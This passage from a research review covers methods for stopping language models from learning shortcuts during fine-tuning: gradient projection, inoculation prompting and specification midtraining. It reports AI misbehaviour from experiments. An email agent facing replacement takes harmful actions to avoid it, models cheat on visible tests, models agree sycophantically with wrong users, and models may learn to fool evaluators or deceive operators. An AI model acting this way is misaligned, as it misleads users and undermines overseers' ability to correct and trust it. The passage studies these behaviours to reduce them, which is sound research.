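3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, this time removing that pattern from every gradient *g*, so that *g* becomes *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ.

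Here ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern the gradient contains. The model can keep any use of the pattern that it learned in pretraining, but fine-tuning cannot add more.

The method assumes that the unwanted factor pushes the weights the same way in every example, and much harder than the task does, and that the task is varied enough to spread its effect over many directions. Then, with enough data, the recovered pattern matches the true one to at least about 1 − 2*m*/(*a*√*r*), where *a* is the average strength of the unwanted factor, *m* is the strength of the task and *r* is the number of directions the task uses. If the unwanted factor is five times as strong as the task and the task uses 16 directions, the match is at least about 0.9 out of 1.

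In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment that the training caused and kept 98% of the task performance. It outperformed the methods that had concept labels on both measures. In a smaller model trained to give bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold.

These results are impressive for a method that isn't told what to remove, but GRASP relies on its assumptions to distinguish the shortcut from the intended task. If the intended task were the simple, uniform pattern, such as answering in Spanish, GRASP could remove the task instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't apply when the assumptions fail, but the algorithm still removes the strongest pattern, whatever it is. They suggest that a person inspect the pattern first, but this again requires someone to recognize the shortcut.

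### Naming the unwanted behaviour in the prompt

Inoculation prompting puts a description of the unwanted behaviour into the training prompts and leaves it out after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems so that every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish once the instruction was removed, but it still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

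Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. In effect, this uses gradient starvation against the shortcut, because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish and little gradient remains to teach the model to use Spanish in general.

In one test, researchers first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and it is still unclear why.

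Every training prompt contains the instruction to speak Spanish, so "always speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to" still fit the training data equally well. If the model learns the second rule, it does so because it could already follow instructions.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on restaurant reviews with ratings from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. This shortcut is not quite perfect, because it doesn't determine the exact rating. They reversed the correlation in the test data. Telling the model to expect higher ratings for ambiance worked best and recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Vaguer instructions worked less well, and instructions about food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse.

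In another experiment, a small model was trained to check users' answers to arithmetic problems. The user was right in every training example, so agreeing was a strictly perfect shortcut. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Most instructions that asserted the user's correctness during training reduced this sycophancy, but their effect depended heavily on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

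Developers can screen instructions by measuring how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In the review experiment, this measure had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the instruction worked. But the screen failed for a base model that learned to write code tailored to a visible test. None of the instructions made that model cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards, which the explanation based on surprise does not easily account for.

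The method has other known failures:

- The developer has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance.
- The behaviour remains available. The model trained on reviews relied more on ambiance when a prompt told it to, and Tan and colleagues could still bring out misalignment with some prompts.
- Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.
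- Longer training may weaken the effect.
- Suppressing one trait can disturb another. GPT-4.1 learned capitals less well when the instruction named Spanish.

Both papers tested only fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning.

### Training on a written specification first

An instruction against a shortcut helps only if someone has noticed the shortcut. A developer can instead explain the intended behaviour to the model before fine-tuning it on ambiguous examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing its specification.

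Their simplest experiment closely matches Waterbirds-100% and its two possible tasks. They wrote two specifications for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability specification preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning data could not have caused this difference, because it was the same for both copies.

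In a more realistic test, models played a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced. The agent could try to prevent this by doing harm. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Specification, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Explaining the reasons for rules also helped. When its specification contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations reduced it to 2%.

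How well the effect survives heavy training afterwards is less clear. With enough fine-tuning on written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the specification stage, though by then both versions were close to zero on the test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with documents that portray AI as aligned or misaligned. The effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests. Unlike the cheese specifications, those documents did not explain the fine-tuning examples that followed, so both findings can be right.

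### When evaluators are never fooled

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that evaluators approve. They want true answers, but an answer that merely looks true to the evaluator earns the same reward. If evaluators are never fooled during training, "true" and "looks true to the evaluator" match perfectly, so the model may learn to aim for the second. Marks and colleagues mention this concern as one reason to develop methods that need no counterexamples. The concern is most serious when a model trains on questions that people can check and later answers questions they cannot.

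The shortcut feature, "looks true to the evaluator", always fits the reward, because the reward is the evaluator's verdict. Truth fits only if the evaluator makes no mistakes. If evaluators approve one false answer in a hundred, the reward favours the shortcut on that answer. Better evaluation can therefore make truth fit the reward as well as the shortcut does, but not better. For truth to fit better, some false answers that convince the evaluator would have to earn a low reward, and someone who knows more than the evaluator would have to identify them. When the two features fit equally well, a model might still learn truth if it is easier to represent than the evaluator's beliefs.

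Langosco and colleagues argue that highly capable systems with the wrong goal might seek power or deceive their operators. This is an inference, as their experiments with games support only the premise that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal. The arithmetic experiment by Wichers and colleagues is closer to this concern, since a model trained only on examples with correct users later agreed with incorrect ones. The tests of ACE on tampered measurements have the same structure, with sensors in place of evaluators.

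Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a strong model (the student) that learns from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher). In their theory, the student outperforms the teacher, given enough labels, if counterexamples are equally common in both models' data. If the proportions differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can vanish no matter how many labels there are. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped in experiments that included Waterbirds. But the theory assumes that the teacher could represent the right rule and makes errors only because its data are limited, which is an easier case than an evaluator who believes a convincing falsehood.

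### What each remedy adds

The remedies differ in what somebody has to supply, and in whether that person must already know the shortcut.

| Remedy | What it adds | Amount in the experiments | Must someone know the shortcut first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the coin | New situations with correct rewards | 2% of levels | Yes |
| Choosing levels by regret | More training on rare situations | At best, one separating level in 100,000 | No, but the generator must vary it |
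| SHIFT | A person's judgement of features | 67 judgements | No, but the person must recognise it |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | One sentence | Yes |
| Specification training | The reasons for the intended behaviour | 41 million tokens of documents for the email agents | No |

New situations in which the shortcut no longer earns the reward provide the strongest evidence against it. They are also the hardest evidence to supply when the shortcut is the evaluator's opinion. A designer can move a coin without knowing how to play the game, but correcting a fooled evaluator requires knowing the right answer. Developers can use questions whose answers they know and the evaluators don't, though a model might then learn to be truthful only on such questions.

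Text takes much less work to produce, but it depends on the model already understanding the words and connecting them with the right behaviour. A specification can state that answers should be true and not merely convincing, but developers would still need some questions on which they know the evaluator is wrong to check whether the model has learned the difference.
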